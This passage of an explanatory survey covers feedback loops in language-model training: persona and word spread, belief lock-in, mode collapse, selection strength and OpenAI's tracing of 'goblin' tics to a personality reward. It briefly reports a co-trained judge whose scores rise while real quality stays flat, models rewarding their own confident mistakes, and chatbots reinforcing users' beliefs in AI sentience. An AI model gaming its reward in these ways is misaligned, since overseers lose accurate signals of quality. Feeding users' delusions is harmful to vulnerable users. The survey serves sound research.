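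Arbitrary details are better evidence of copying than broad themes. Scholars who trace the ancestry of manuscripts look for shared mistakes, because two scribes are unlikely to make the same odd mistake independently. In the spiral texts, the equivalent would be an invented name or a misspelling that the model never produces in a fresh chat. The personas' frequent use of "ache" for their lack of memory between chats is a candidate, since the reader with the 2023 examples had never seen the word used that way. But it could be a habit of GPT-4o, so someone would have to check how often GPT-4o produces it without a seed.

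Private chat logs would settle many individual cases, because they show whether the persona appeared before or after the user pasted something in. In the logs studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), claims that the AI is sentient recur across users, and one user eventually gave the chatbot a large amount of text about AI consciousness and "emergence". That user's later conversation is weak evidence of what the chatbot would have produced without that text.

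We can't tell from this whether the manifestos have changed any later model. To find out, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the spiral texts and one without, and compare how readily each produces the persona.

### Words that people pick up, and words they avoid

Single words are easier to track than personas. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) reports that "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words in scientific abstracts between 2020 and 2024, and "underscores" from 4.5 to 45.2. But chatbots wrote or edited many of those abstracts. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that they did so for at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024. The rise may therefore show only that people paste chatbot text into their abstracts.

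Speech is better evidence than writing that people have picked up the words themselves. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) examined podcasts and 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. It compared "delve" with a synthetic control, a weighted blend of other words chosen to match its trend before ChatGPT's release. After the release, "delve" rose above the blend. To see how often that happens by chance, the researchers ran the same analysis on words that had no reason to rise, and the result for the talks was significant (*p* = 0.01). Some speakers may have read scripts polished by a chatbot, but "delve" also rose in spontaneous speech on the podcasts, and a separate analysis of 22 million words of unscripted podcasts is consistent with this.

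The overuse probably comes from feedback training. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports that model architecture and training data do not explain it, and that a study of a Llama model links it more directly to human feedback. If so, a preference in the ratings has spread to people who never rated anything. Transcripts of their podcasts may well be in later training data, but nobody has shown that a model uses a word more often because people learned it from an earlier model.

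People can also select against a pattern. Mezeklieva (2026), in *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, describes how use of "delve" began to decline soon after researchers and online communities had identified it as a sign of machine writing, while less notorious markers such as "significant" kept rising. Public discussion apparently made "delve" less common, although it had helped Sydney to spread. This is presumably because people wanted to meet Sydney but didn't want others to think a machine had written their work.

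Avoidance may not fully explain the decline, because the models changed too. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* found that GPT-4o overused "delve" less than its predecessor did. Either cause could make the word rarer in text written with chatbots, so the clearest evidence of avoidance would again come from speech, or from authors who don't use chatbots.

Mezeklieva tested avoidance directly with a chain of human editors. Each participant edited a news article to make it read as more human, and unlike a simulated language model that had supposedly learned the previous participants' tricks. The participants judged that they could still find improvements in every planned round, but their vocabulary became steadily less varied. Groups that use language to keep outsiders out can develop new slang, but these participants could not coordinate on any and mostly simplified the text. The study relied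 on the editors' own judgement, so it doesn't show that other readers would have found the texts more human.

### The lock-in hypothesis

People can pick up opinions as well as words from a chatbot. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that this can entrench a false belief in a whole population. A model learns an opinion from its users and repeats it to them, and they mistake the repetition for independent support. The model then learns this greater confidence from them.

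In their mathematical version, one model and *N* − 1 users estimate an unknown number. Everyone takes a fresh, slightly wrong measurement in each round. The model gives each user's stated belief a weight λ₁, and each user gives the model's a weight λ₂, where 1 means as much trust as in one's own belief. Suppose the model becomes one unit more confident. Each user's confidence then rises by λ₂, and the model learns λ₁ of every such rise, so the unit comes back as (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ units of apparent evidence. The beliefs lock in if

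$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

Above this threshold, the echo grows exponentially while real evidence arrives at a constant rate, so the errors in the first few measurements are never corrected. With 100 users, a little more than a tenth of full trust in each direction is enough to cross the threshold.

With a hundred million users, the condition for lock-in seems almost impossible to avoid, but Qiu and colleagues note that trust in each individual tends to shrink as a group grows. If the model gives all its users together only as much weight as its own belief, λ₁ is 1/(*N* − 1), and lock-in requires users to trust the model more than themselves. The theorem also guarantees only that the final estimate is not exactly right. The group locks in an answer close to the truth if users' initial errors are independent, because they largely cancel out, but the answer can be far off if most users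 start with the same error.

In the simulations, GPT-4.1 nano played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played an authority that read their opinions, summarised them and advised each person. On all four topics, views that began spread out converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because one model played every part, the group may simply have moved to that model's own attractor, as texts do in rewriting chains. Rerunning the simulations with an authority that can't see the group's opinions would show how much the feedback contributes.

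### Diversity in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also looked for the effect in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. It covers about 838,000 conversations and 167,000 users over a year. They extracted 5.4 million concepts, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and focused on the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. For two concepts *u* and *v* drawn at random from users' messages, let |*T*ᵤᵥ| be the size of the smallest branch that contains both, and |*T*| the size of the whole tree. Their measure, lineage diversity, is

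$$D=1-\frac{\log \mathrm{E}\big[\,|T|/|T_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log|T|}$$

It is 1 if no two concepts share anything below the root, and 0 if all are identical. It would be 0.5 if every pair shared a branch of about 2,300 concepts.

The measure *D* is very sensitive to exact repetition. If one pair in 1,000 is identical and all other pairs are completely unrelated, *D* drops to about 0.45. A few popular prompts could therefore lower it considerably while most conversations stayed as varied as before. Qiu and colleagues removed about 98,000 conversations that looked like automated use, and they also checked other measures.

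The simplest prediction was that diversity would fall over time. On moral, political and religious concepts, it fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The other prediction was that the trend would bend downwards at each switch to a new version. On the main measure, this happened at all three switches in the data, but the results were weaker on other measures, especially for the last GPT-3.5 version. Among the most active 1% of users, version switches were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of those results were statistically significant.

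The argument from release dates attributes a sudden bend to the new version, which is valid only if everything else that affects conversations changes smoothly. With only three dates, a holiday or news event at the wrong moment could distort the result. Even if a new version caused the bend, this would not establish the loop, because a release changes many things at once. A model that gives narrower replies will draw narrower follow-up messages whether or not it has learned anything from users. To test the loop, a company could randomly assign users to two versions that differ only in whether recent conversations were in their training data. Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as early-stage and suggest that companies run randomised experiments.

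### When tastes follow the model

In the lock-in model, there is a true answer that people get wrong. Often, though, no answer is correct and people choose by taste. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* shows how chance earlier events can then decide the outcome. Each model still trains on the outputs that users picked, but users' preferences also shift slightly towards whatever that model produces.

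Suppose a model uses garden metaphors in 60% of its answers and sea metaphors in 40%, and users like both equally. With fixed tastes, the mix would stay there apart from drift. Now let *p* be the share of garden metaphors and *d* their advantage in reward, which starts at zero. With very many candidates per choice, and tastes that move a tenth of the way in each round, the update is

$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}}=\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}\,e^{d_t},\qquad d_{t+1}=0.9\,d_t+0.1\,(2p_{t+1}-1)$$

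Users see more gardens than seas, so they come to like gardens slightly better and pick them more often. The next model then shows even more gardens. Gardens reach 80% after ten rounds and 99% after eighteen. Seas would have taken over in the same way if they had started at 60%, and chance would have decided the outcome if the two had started even.

This is why there are many possible end states. Any kind of output can be the one that remains, because once a model produces only that kind, users have come to prefer it and have nothing else to pick. The exception is two outputs that users can't tell apart, since neither can gain an advantage. The paper's theorem about lock-in is narrower than the example, and applies only when one output already makes up more than three-quarters of the total and users' tastes are close to it.

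Reference data reduce the influence of the starting mix, because they add the same material in every round. In the metaphor example, suppose the reference data are half gardens and half seas. If they make up a fifth of each round's training data, the metaphor that started ahead stays ahead, and the mix settles at about 81 to 19. If they make up a third or more, the mix always settles at an even split.

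The general proof requires far more reference data. It guarantees a single end state only if reference data make up over five-sixths of the total even when users are almost indifferent, and about 99.7% at the strength of preference in the metaphor example. These are worst-case bounds. In experiments with small images, the simulated users' preferences were much stronger, but 90% reference data still kept the ten classes nearly equal, whether the users had started out preferring aeroplanes or cats.

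Without reference data, aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% of the images in 20 rounds, and a run that started with a preference for cats ended with cats instead. This supports the theory less than it seems to, because users' preferences strongly favoured one class from the start and moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round. Fixed preferences would have led to much the same collapse. A better test would start with users who have no preference and a model that happens to produce more aeroplanes.

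## Setting the strength of selection

Most patterns get far less consistent support than the simulated users gave to aeroplanes or cats. A loop settles when the same preference acts in every round and is strong enough to outweigh sampling noise. If nothing opposes the preference, the favoured pattern takes over, but reference data or a KL penalty towards a fixed model can hold it at an intermediate share. If the preference is too weak to outweigh the noise at the batch size used, or if the judge's standard changes along with the model, the loop wanders.

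### Measuring strength

Strength is easiest to measure in log-odds, because the shifts from successive rounds add up. Suppose answers with a pattern earn slightly more reward than answers without it, by a gap of δ. For small gaps, the log-odds of a rare pattern then shift by these amounts:

| Arrangement | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|
| One round, one winner among *K* candidates | δ(*K* − 1)/*K* |
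| One round, very many candidates | δ |
| One RLHF run to completion, with KL penalty β | δ/β |
| *t* rounds, each starting from the last model | *t* times the shift of one round |

Adding candidates soon makes little difference. Two candidates give half of δ, four give three-quarters, and no number gives more than δ. Each halving of β doubles the shift, with no such limit. But if every RLHF run uses the same fixed reference model, repeating the run adds nothing, because each run has the same target.

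Many loops instead keep a fixed share of the answers with the highest scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the top half average 0.80 standard deviations above the mean, and the top tenth average 1.75. Keeping a tenth instead of a half therefore makes selection about 2.2 times as strong, but it also leaves a fifth as many answers to train on, which raises the sampling noise by about 2.2 times. Selection is strongest relative to noise when the loop keeps about 27% of the candidates, assuming their number is fixed and the judge's scores are only loosely related to the pattern. A developer who tightens a filter to make a loop more predictable may gain nothing unless the model also writes more candidates.

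### When a small advantage beats chance

With pure drift, a pattern's chance of taking over equals its starting share. The population geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out how an advantage changes that chance. If the pattern starts at share *p*, its odds grow by a fraction *s* in each round, and each round passes on *N* outputs, the probability that it takes over is approximately

$$P=\frac{1-e^{-2Nsp}}{1-e^{-2Ns}}$$

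When raters choose between two candidates, *s* is twice the amount by which the win rate exceeds one half. An advantage of 0.001 means winning 50.05% of contests, and 0.05 means winning 52.5%. For a pattern that starts at 2%, the formula gives:

| Advantage *s* | *N* = 100 | *N* = 1,000 | *N* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.001 | 2.2% | 4.5% | 33% |
| 0.01 | 4.5% | 33% | 98% |
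| 0.05 | 18% | 86% | nearly 100% |

For a given starting share, only the product of *N* and *s* matters, so making the batch ten times larger has the same effect as making the advantage ten times larger. Advantages well below 1/*N* have little effect. With 1,000 outputs, even a pattern with a disadvantage of 0.001 still takes over in 0.6% of runs.

*N* is the effective number of training examples, which is usually smaller than the actual number. A thousand answers made up of 100 groups of ten near-copies behave more like 100 answers. When the batch size varies between rounds, the small rounds cause most of the drift. For example, nine rounds of 10,000 answers and one round of 100 produce about as much drift as ten rounds of 917.

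The formula also assumes that the advantage is small and constant, that copying is perfect, and that a lost pattern never returns. The last assumption is often false for language models. A pattern with an advantage of 0.05 that appears once in 1,000 outputs has only a 9.5% chance of taking over, but if the model keeps reintroducing it, it has about an even chance of taking over within seven attempts. For such patterns, the formula is more useful for estimating how long takeover will be delayed than whether it will eventually happen.

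Takeover is also slow. Even without noise, a pattern with an advantage of 0.05 needs about 160 rounds to go from 2% to 98%. After ten rounds with 1,000 outputs each, its expected gain is about one percentage point, while the typical random change is 1.4 points. In a ten-round run, the pattern that would eventually take over will therefore often become less common.

### Forecasting a run from its first round

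In July 2026, as part of a five-week project on how a model's values change under feedback (value dynamics), a researcher tested whether early measurements can predict a loop's outcome. The researcher fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round, the loop collected six candidate answers per prompt. A judge compared each candidate with an alternative answer and kept the two it ranked highest. The model then trained on the kept answers, and the researcher measured its value again on separate prompts. The judges and the sources of candidates and alternatives varied between runs.

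For gambling, the value was the share of answers that chose the risky option. For code, the original base model read the trained model's answers to three questions about its own coding habits and scored how insecure they were, from 0 to 1.

The forecast uses two quantities. Spread is the standard deviation of the value among a prompt's six candidates. Agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value. The rule is

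$$\text{average of kept answers}-\text{average of all candidates}\;\approx\;\text{spread}\times\text{agreement}$$

and the next model's value should match the average of the kept answers. This is the selection term of the Price equation in different units. It has no factor for the share kept, but this design barely needs one, because the best two of six draws from a bell curve average 0.95 standard deviations above the mean. A loop that kept the best of a hundred would need a factor of about 2.5.

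Suppose 30% of the answers to each prompt choose the gamble and agreement is 0.5. The spread of this yes-or-no value is √(0.3 × 0.7), or 0.46, so the share rises by 0.5 × 0.46, or 0.23, to 53%. It reaches 78% after the second round and 99% after the third, leaving almost no spread for the judge to act on.

The real runs also moved mostly in their first rounds and then levelled off. The forecasts beat the assumption of no change by a wide margin (errors are average absolute errors on the scale from 0 to 1):

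| Forecast | Error | Error if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Next value, from the average of the kept answers (340 rounds) | 0.081 | 0.128 |
| One round ahead, from first-round measurements | 0.100 | 0.31 |
| Four rounds ahead, from first-round measurements | 0.130 | 0.43 |
| Final value, from first-round measurements | 0.118 | 0.431 |

Predicting no change is an easy baseline to beat when the runs move this much. A harder baseline would predict that every run goes to 0 or 1, depending on the sign of its first-round agreement. The product of spread and agreement also accounted for 80% of the variance in what judges kept, across 367 rounds. But that calculation used the judge's scores from the same round, so it confirms the arithmetic of selection more than it tests a prediction.

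The researcher then added noise to represent three sources of error: the value was measured from a limited number of answers, the judge's picks missed the predicted average, and training missed the average of the kept answers. Simulated runs accumulated slightly more round-to-round change than real ones (0.709 against 0.648). They reversed direction about as often (1.22 against 1.20 times per run), and their endpoints had a similar standard deviation (0.387 against 0.370). The researcher set the size of the noise from the real runs, so the similar scatter is partly built in, and the match in reversals is more informative. The model's 80% bands contained 89% of the final values, so they were a little too wide.

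Two interventions, each tested in a single experiment, worked as the rule predicts. In one run, the value had stopped moving because the candidates had become nearly identical. Adding answers from the base model restored the spread, and the judge's preference began to move the value again. In another run, the value had climbed almost to the maximum for risk-taking. The researcher replaced the judge with a rule that always favoured the least risky answer, which set agreement to −1, and the value fell.

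The loops were short, the models were small, and every round used filtered SFT, so results might differ with DPO or reinforcement learning. Most of the remaining forecast error came from changes during a run in the judge's agreement with the value. This agreement can fade even when the judge's preferences stay fixed. For example, a judge that prefers confident answers will favour gambling while the candidates that gamble sound more confident, but will stop favouring it once all candidates sound equally confident. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seeds, changes in agreement strengthened the value in some runs and weakened it in others, which no forecast based on first-round agreement can anticipate.

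### Sixty runs from one model

When a model rates its own answers, training can change how it rates them as well as how it answers. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, on 2,400 prompts about moral dilemmas, AI risk and the model itself. The training algorithm, GRPO, compared each answer's reward with the average for a group of 16 answers to the same prompt. After each answer, the model had to give a reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria provided.

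In half of the 60 runs, the model was only asked what reward it would give its answer. In the other half, it was told that it was in training, could use the chance to shape itself, and should name the reward it wanted. The rating was rewarded only for being a valid number, so training did not directly encourage high scores.

All the runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but they produced very different personas, including a lover of the universe, a Party loyalist, and one that wrote hyphenated word salad. One model praised its own answer as a well-structured draft worth "a full Band 10/10". The original model always identified itself as Alibaba's Qwen3.5, while trained versions claimed to be anything from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China. Many also claimed feelings or consciousness, which the original had always denied. Zhong points out that many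 of the trained models answered yes to almost any question, so claims about feelings or consciousness need to be filtered for general agreeableness.

Within a run, answers to different questions mostly fitted the same persona. So reinforcement was strong enough to give each model a consistent character, but it did not favour the same character in every run.

The initial ratings may explain this, because they barely distinguished good answers from bad ones. Before training, the model gave a single number in only 71 of 248 replies to the plain question, and 42 of those numbers were 9. The standard form of GRPO also divides each reward by the group's standard deviation, which removes the size of the differences. If fifteen answers get a 9 and one gets an 8, the 8 is penalized exactly as much as a 0 would be. If Zhong used that form, accidental differences in rating affected training as much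 as real ones.

Those accidents could then last, because the same weights produced both the answers and the ratings. A model that has drifted towards cosmic language may come to rate cosmic language highly. This explanation remains a conjecture, since Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project and did not test most design choices separately.

Similar loops do fail this way. In the simulation in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, a judge trained alongside the model drifted from the true standard almost immediately. Its scores kept rising while real quality stayed flat, and one seed got stuck at a much worse solution than the rest. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* traces a related failure to models that reward their own confident mistakes.

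Weak selection and a poorly anchored judge can both make runs diverge, but they call for different remedies. Under weak selection, a larger batch reduces the random variation that hides a pattern's small, constant advantage. When the judge follows the model, no pattern has a constant advantage, and a larger batch only delays the divergence. In the earlier example of garden and sea metaphors, where users' tastes moved a tenth of the way towards the model's output each round, a small lead near an even split grows by about 20% per round. A batch ten times as large shrinks the initial accidental lead to about a third, but the lead grows back to its original size in about six rounds.

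Freezing the judge would help show whether the 60 runs in Zhong's set-up scattered because the judge changed during training or because the signal was too weak. The original model would rate every answer throughout training, and several ratings per answer would reduce the noise. If the runs then ended in similar places, changes in the judge had caused the scatter. If they still scattered with a frozen judge whose ratings stayed noisy, the signal was too weak.

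### What strong selection costs

Strong selection by a consistent judge makes a loop predictable but reduces variety. When a model's responses become less varied after training such as RLHF, this is usually called mode collapse. According to *Generative AI mode collapse*, it persists because individual answers look better and the sameness shows only across many of them. A reader of one story cannot tell that the heroine is nearly always called Elara, a name that *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) mentions as typical of Google's Gemma models.

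Raising the temperature, a common remedy, does little once one answer has nearly all the probability. If a model gives one of two possible answers 99.9% of the time, doubling the temperature lowers that only to 97%.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss at each stage of training in Olmo 3, an open family of models. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and calculated how far apart the answers were in meaning. The "Think" models learned from the written reasoning of two teacher models. The "Instruct" models had broader examples, and the "RL-Zero" models skipped SFT and DPO. The figures are changes in variety as a percentage of the base model's:

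| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites other work that attributes the loss of variety to preference training and finds that SFT preserves variety. The Olmo results suggest that which stage reduces variety depends on the training examples, since Think and Instruct used the same sequence of methods. The loss was also partly reversible. Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT model and recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety.

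Some of the loss of variety is welcome, because it consists of mistakes the model no longer makes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the decline remained on a set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. In creative writing, the final Think and Instruct models beat the base model in over 97% of comparisons, but a set of 16 stories was only as varied as about 2.6 completely different stories, down from 6.9.

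The usual checks for collapse can miss a loss of variety in meaning, so a loop needs to measure that too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends watching the entropy of responses, the share of unique word sequences and the spread of rewards, and treating a fall in all three as collapse. In Think's stories, however, variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

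### Where the narrowing comes from

Raters seem to prefer typical text even when it is no more correct. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and checked whether the answer with the higher probability under a base model got a higher rating for helpfulness. It tended to, with a weight α of 0.57 under one base model and 0.65 under another. If the reward includes α times an answer's log-probability, training with a KL penalty gives equally good answers the probabilities

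$$p_{\text{new}}(x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{reference}}(x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. Two equally good jokes that the base model told 60% and 40% of the time would end up at 94% and 6%.

The formula probably overstates the effect for longer answers, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability *per token*, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If the bias works per token, the exponent for a 100-token answer is about 1.06, and the jokes end up at 61% and 39%. The preference for typical text looks real, but its contribution to mode collapse is much less certain than the formula suggests.

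A weak KL penalty can also let training turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. Suppose 60% of people prefer one answer to another, and the reference model writes both equally often. With β = 1, the trained model gives the majority's favourite 60% of the time, but with β = 0.1 it does so 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves a general result of this kind. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty always leaves every answer some probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. But that probability can be too small to matter to a user. If our metaphor starts in 2% of answers and people prefer answers with it 60% of the time, training to completion with β = 0.01 leaves about one answer in 10<sup>16</sup> without it.

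Raising β is not a free remedy, because the reference model, as *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, serves users less well.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers narrows models very quickly. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven models without a KL penalty. Entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about its next token, fell by 73% in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training. The models made 76% of their eventual improvement in the same period. Performance *R* and entropy *H* followed

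$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. Once entropy reaches zero, performance can rise no further than *b* − *a*. On this account, early collapse puts a ceiling on what the model can still learn.

A reward for correct answers can also select for a format. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning amplifies one dominant kind of output from the pretraining data, and that the kind amplified depends on the model's size. The covariance rule may explain this. Suppose a model writes 30% of its solutions as code and 70% as prose, and gets 60% of the code solutions right but only 50% of the prose ones. Keeping only correct solutions multiplies the odds of code by 1.2 each round, so code rises to 73% of solutions in ten rounds, even though the reward doesn't depend on format. A larger model might do better in prose, and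 the same reward would then select for prose.

### Methods that restore variety

Collapse isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's outputs can also be more varied than the target text, and that fine-tuning can correct the mismatch in either direction. It helps to decide how much variety is right before trying to increase it.

One group of methods changes what training rewards. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* introduces Soft Preference Learning, which splits the KL penalty into one term that rewards entropy and another that keeps the model near its reference. With separate weights α and β for these terms, the trained distribution is proportional to

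$$p_{\text{reference}}^{\,\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r/\alpha}$$

The developer can then keep α high for variety and β low to weaken the reference model's influence. In the 60–40 example, α = 1 keeps the majority's favourite at 60%, whatever the value of β.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward, with the KL penalty only counteracting the collapse. Its remedy divides each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability, so outcomes no longer gain an advantage from already being common. Two outcomes with rewards of 3 and 2 then settle at probabilities of 60% and 40%, whereas ordinary training would move them towards 100% and 0%. The method suits tasks with several acceptable answers better than tasks where the lower reward means a mistake.

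*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several methods that change the training examples or add novelty to the objective. DivPO, the method from *Diverse Preference Optimization*, protects answers that are rare but good. Spectrum Tuning trains on many valid outputs for the same task, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. Measuring novelty also requires comparing meaning. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied models that train on mathematics questions they write themselves. Checks for similar wording missed mathematically equivalent questions, so the questions became repetitive over the rounds. Their remedy is to compare pairs of questions with a frozen base model, whose judgments cannot drift during training.

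*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes the loss of entropy mainly to tokens that are already probable and better rewarded than average. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, two methods from Cui and colleagues, limit the updates on those tokens. Clip-Higher, an earlier method, lets rare but successful tokens gain more probability in one update. verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for an open-source training library, compares all three methods with ordinary GRPO on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The average score over several tests was 45.8 with GRPO, 47.2 with Clip-Higher, 50.3 with Clip-Cov and 52.2 with KL-Cov. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain over GRPO was only about two points. Raising the temperature while generating training answers is simpler, but according to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), this only delays the loss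 of entropy.

Prompts can recover some variety without any training. Verbalized sampling asks a model for several answers and their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee with the chance of each. In creative writing, Zhang and colleagues found that this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as a direct request and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that prompting or sampling alone cannot fix the collapse, but they tested suppressing the model's written reasoning, not verbalized sampling.

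Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a request for all the answers at once. When models could list up to 50 answers to simple questions, Llama 8B covered 90% of the valid answers when asked for probabilities and 89% when not, while GPT-4o covered 84% and 90%. Zhang and colleagues found an advantage over plain lists in creative writing, so the probabilities may matter more there.

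Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought* describes another prompt, which tells the model to write a random string and derive its choice from it. This prompt brought some reasoning models close to true random sampling on tasks such as coin flips. Neither technique changes the weights, so they can stop a loop's outputs from narrowing only if the judge accepts the more varied answers and those answers enter the next round's training data.

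### Choosing which setting to change

Different causes can produce the same average, so it helps to run the loop from several random seeds and record spread and agreement in every round before changing a setting.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Setting to change |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern's share jumps up and down, and seeds disagree | Selection is weak relative to sampling noise | Use larger batches with fewer near-copies; collect several ratings per answer |
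| Each seed moves steadily, but in its own direction, while the judge's scores rise | The judge changes with the model | Freeze the judge or use outside raters; add reference data |
| Movement stops although the judge still has a clear preference | The candidates have become too similar | Add answers from the base model or from people |
| The pattern rises for some rounds and then falls | Agreement has changed, or a few excellent answers have started to dominate | Measure agreement every round; recalculate any penalty |
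| The pattern keeps growing past the intended level | A small preference accumulates over rounds | Use a fixed reference model for the KL penalty; run fewer rounds |
| Wording varies but meaning does not | SFT examples are too narrow, or preference training is too strong | Broaden the examples; raise β or reward entropy separately |
| Entropy drops early and test scores level off | Updates favour tokens that are already probable | Try KL-Cov or Clip-Cov |
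| One format crowds out the others | The format succeeds slightly more often | Balance the formats among the kept answers |
| Answers are varied but often irrelevant or wrong | The model is more varied than the task requires | Lower the temperature; fine-tune on examples with the right variety |

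## Tracing a pattern that has spread and removing it

A pattern common enough to annoy people may already be in a model's weights, its training data and the text of ongoing conversations. In April 2026, OpenAI described how it traced the creature metaphors in its GPT-5 models. The investigation is a good template for an audit, although OpenAI did not test each suspected cause separately.

### Counting the words

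In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%.

OpenAI published no absolute rates. A 175% rise could take a word from one answer in 100,000 to one in 36,000, which hardly anyone would notice, or from one in 1,000 to one in 364.

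A word can also become more common in real use because people start asking about different things. Suppose "goblin" appears in 20% of answers about fantasy games and 0.1% of all others. If conversations about these games grow from 1% to 3% of the total, the share of all answers containing the word rises from 0.30% to 0.70%, an increase of 133%, without any change in the model. Comparing rates within each topic, or giving both models the same prompts, removes this effect. OpenAI does not say whether it did either, but its later findings make a change in topics an unlikely explanation for the increase in goblins.

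### Finding where the words are concentrated

GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, and this time OpenAI split the mentions by the personality users had selected. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

OpenAI reasonably argued that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly, but the concentration of goblin mentions in Nerdy responses does not show that training was responsible. The Nerdy prompt told the model to be playful and to treat the world as strange, which might lead a model to mention goblins even if it had never been rewarded for doing so. OpenAI accepts that the prompt explains part of the behaviour. Giving the same prompt to a version saved before the personality training would have shown how much the prompt contributed.

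### Comparing rewards for similar answers

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with those words higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

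Comparing answers to the same task rules out topic as the explanation. But 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how large the advantage was or how often an answer with a goblin won. OpenAI also doesn't report the number of datasets. The figure could be 16 out of 21 or 160 out of 210, and the second would be much stronger evidence.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the reward favoured the word itself or the playful answers in which it appeared. To find out, an auditor could replace "goblin" with "bug" in each answer and score it again. If the score drops, the reward favours the word. If it doesn't, the word was spreading along with the playful style, and banning it might lead to another creature replacing it. OpenAI did find other creature words like this, including "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon".

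### How the habit spread beyond one personality

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without it. OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. It concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training.

For a rare word, equal proportional growth means an equal shift in log-odds, as we would expect if the Nerdy training had changed weights that all the personalities share. However, a second reward that favoured playful language everywhere would produce the same result. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would settle which explanation is right, but OpenAI reports no such run.

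Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of spread in small models. They trained each model with SFT on answers that all mentioned goblins, using a single system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), and then tested it with other system prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers with that prompt and 39.4% with others. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, the habit spread much less, and the rate of goblin mentions was about 62 percentage points higher with that prompt than with others.

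They attribute the difference to how close the training prompt is to the model's default persona. For each of 15 prompts, they averaged the model's internal activations over 10,000 web texts and measured how far this average was from the one without a system prompt. In Qwen3-4B, this distance correlated at 0.72 with how narrowly a habit spread, averaged over four habits.

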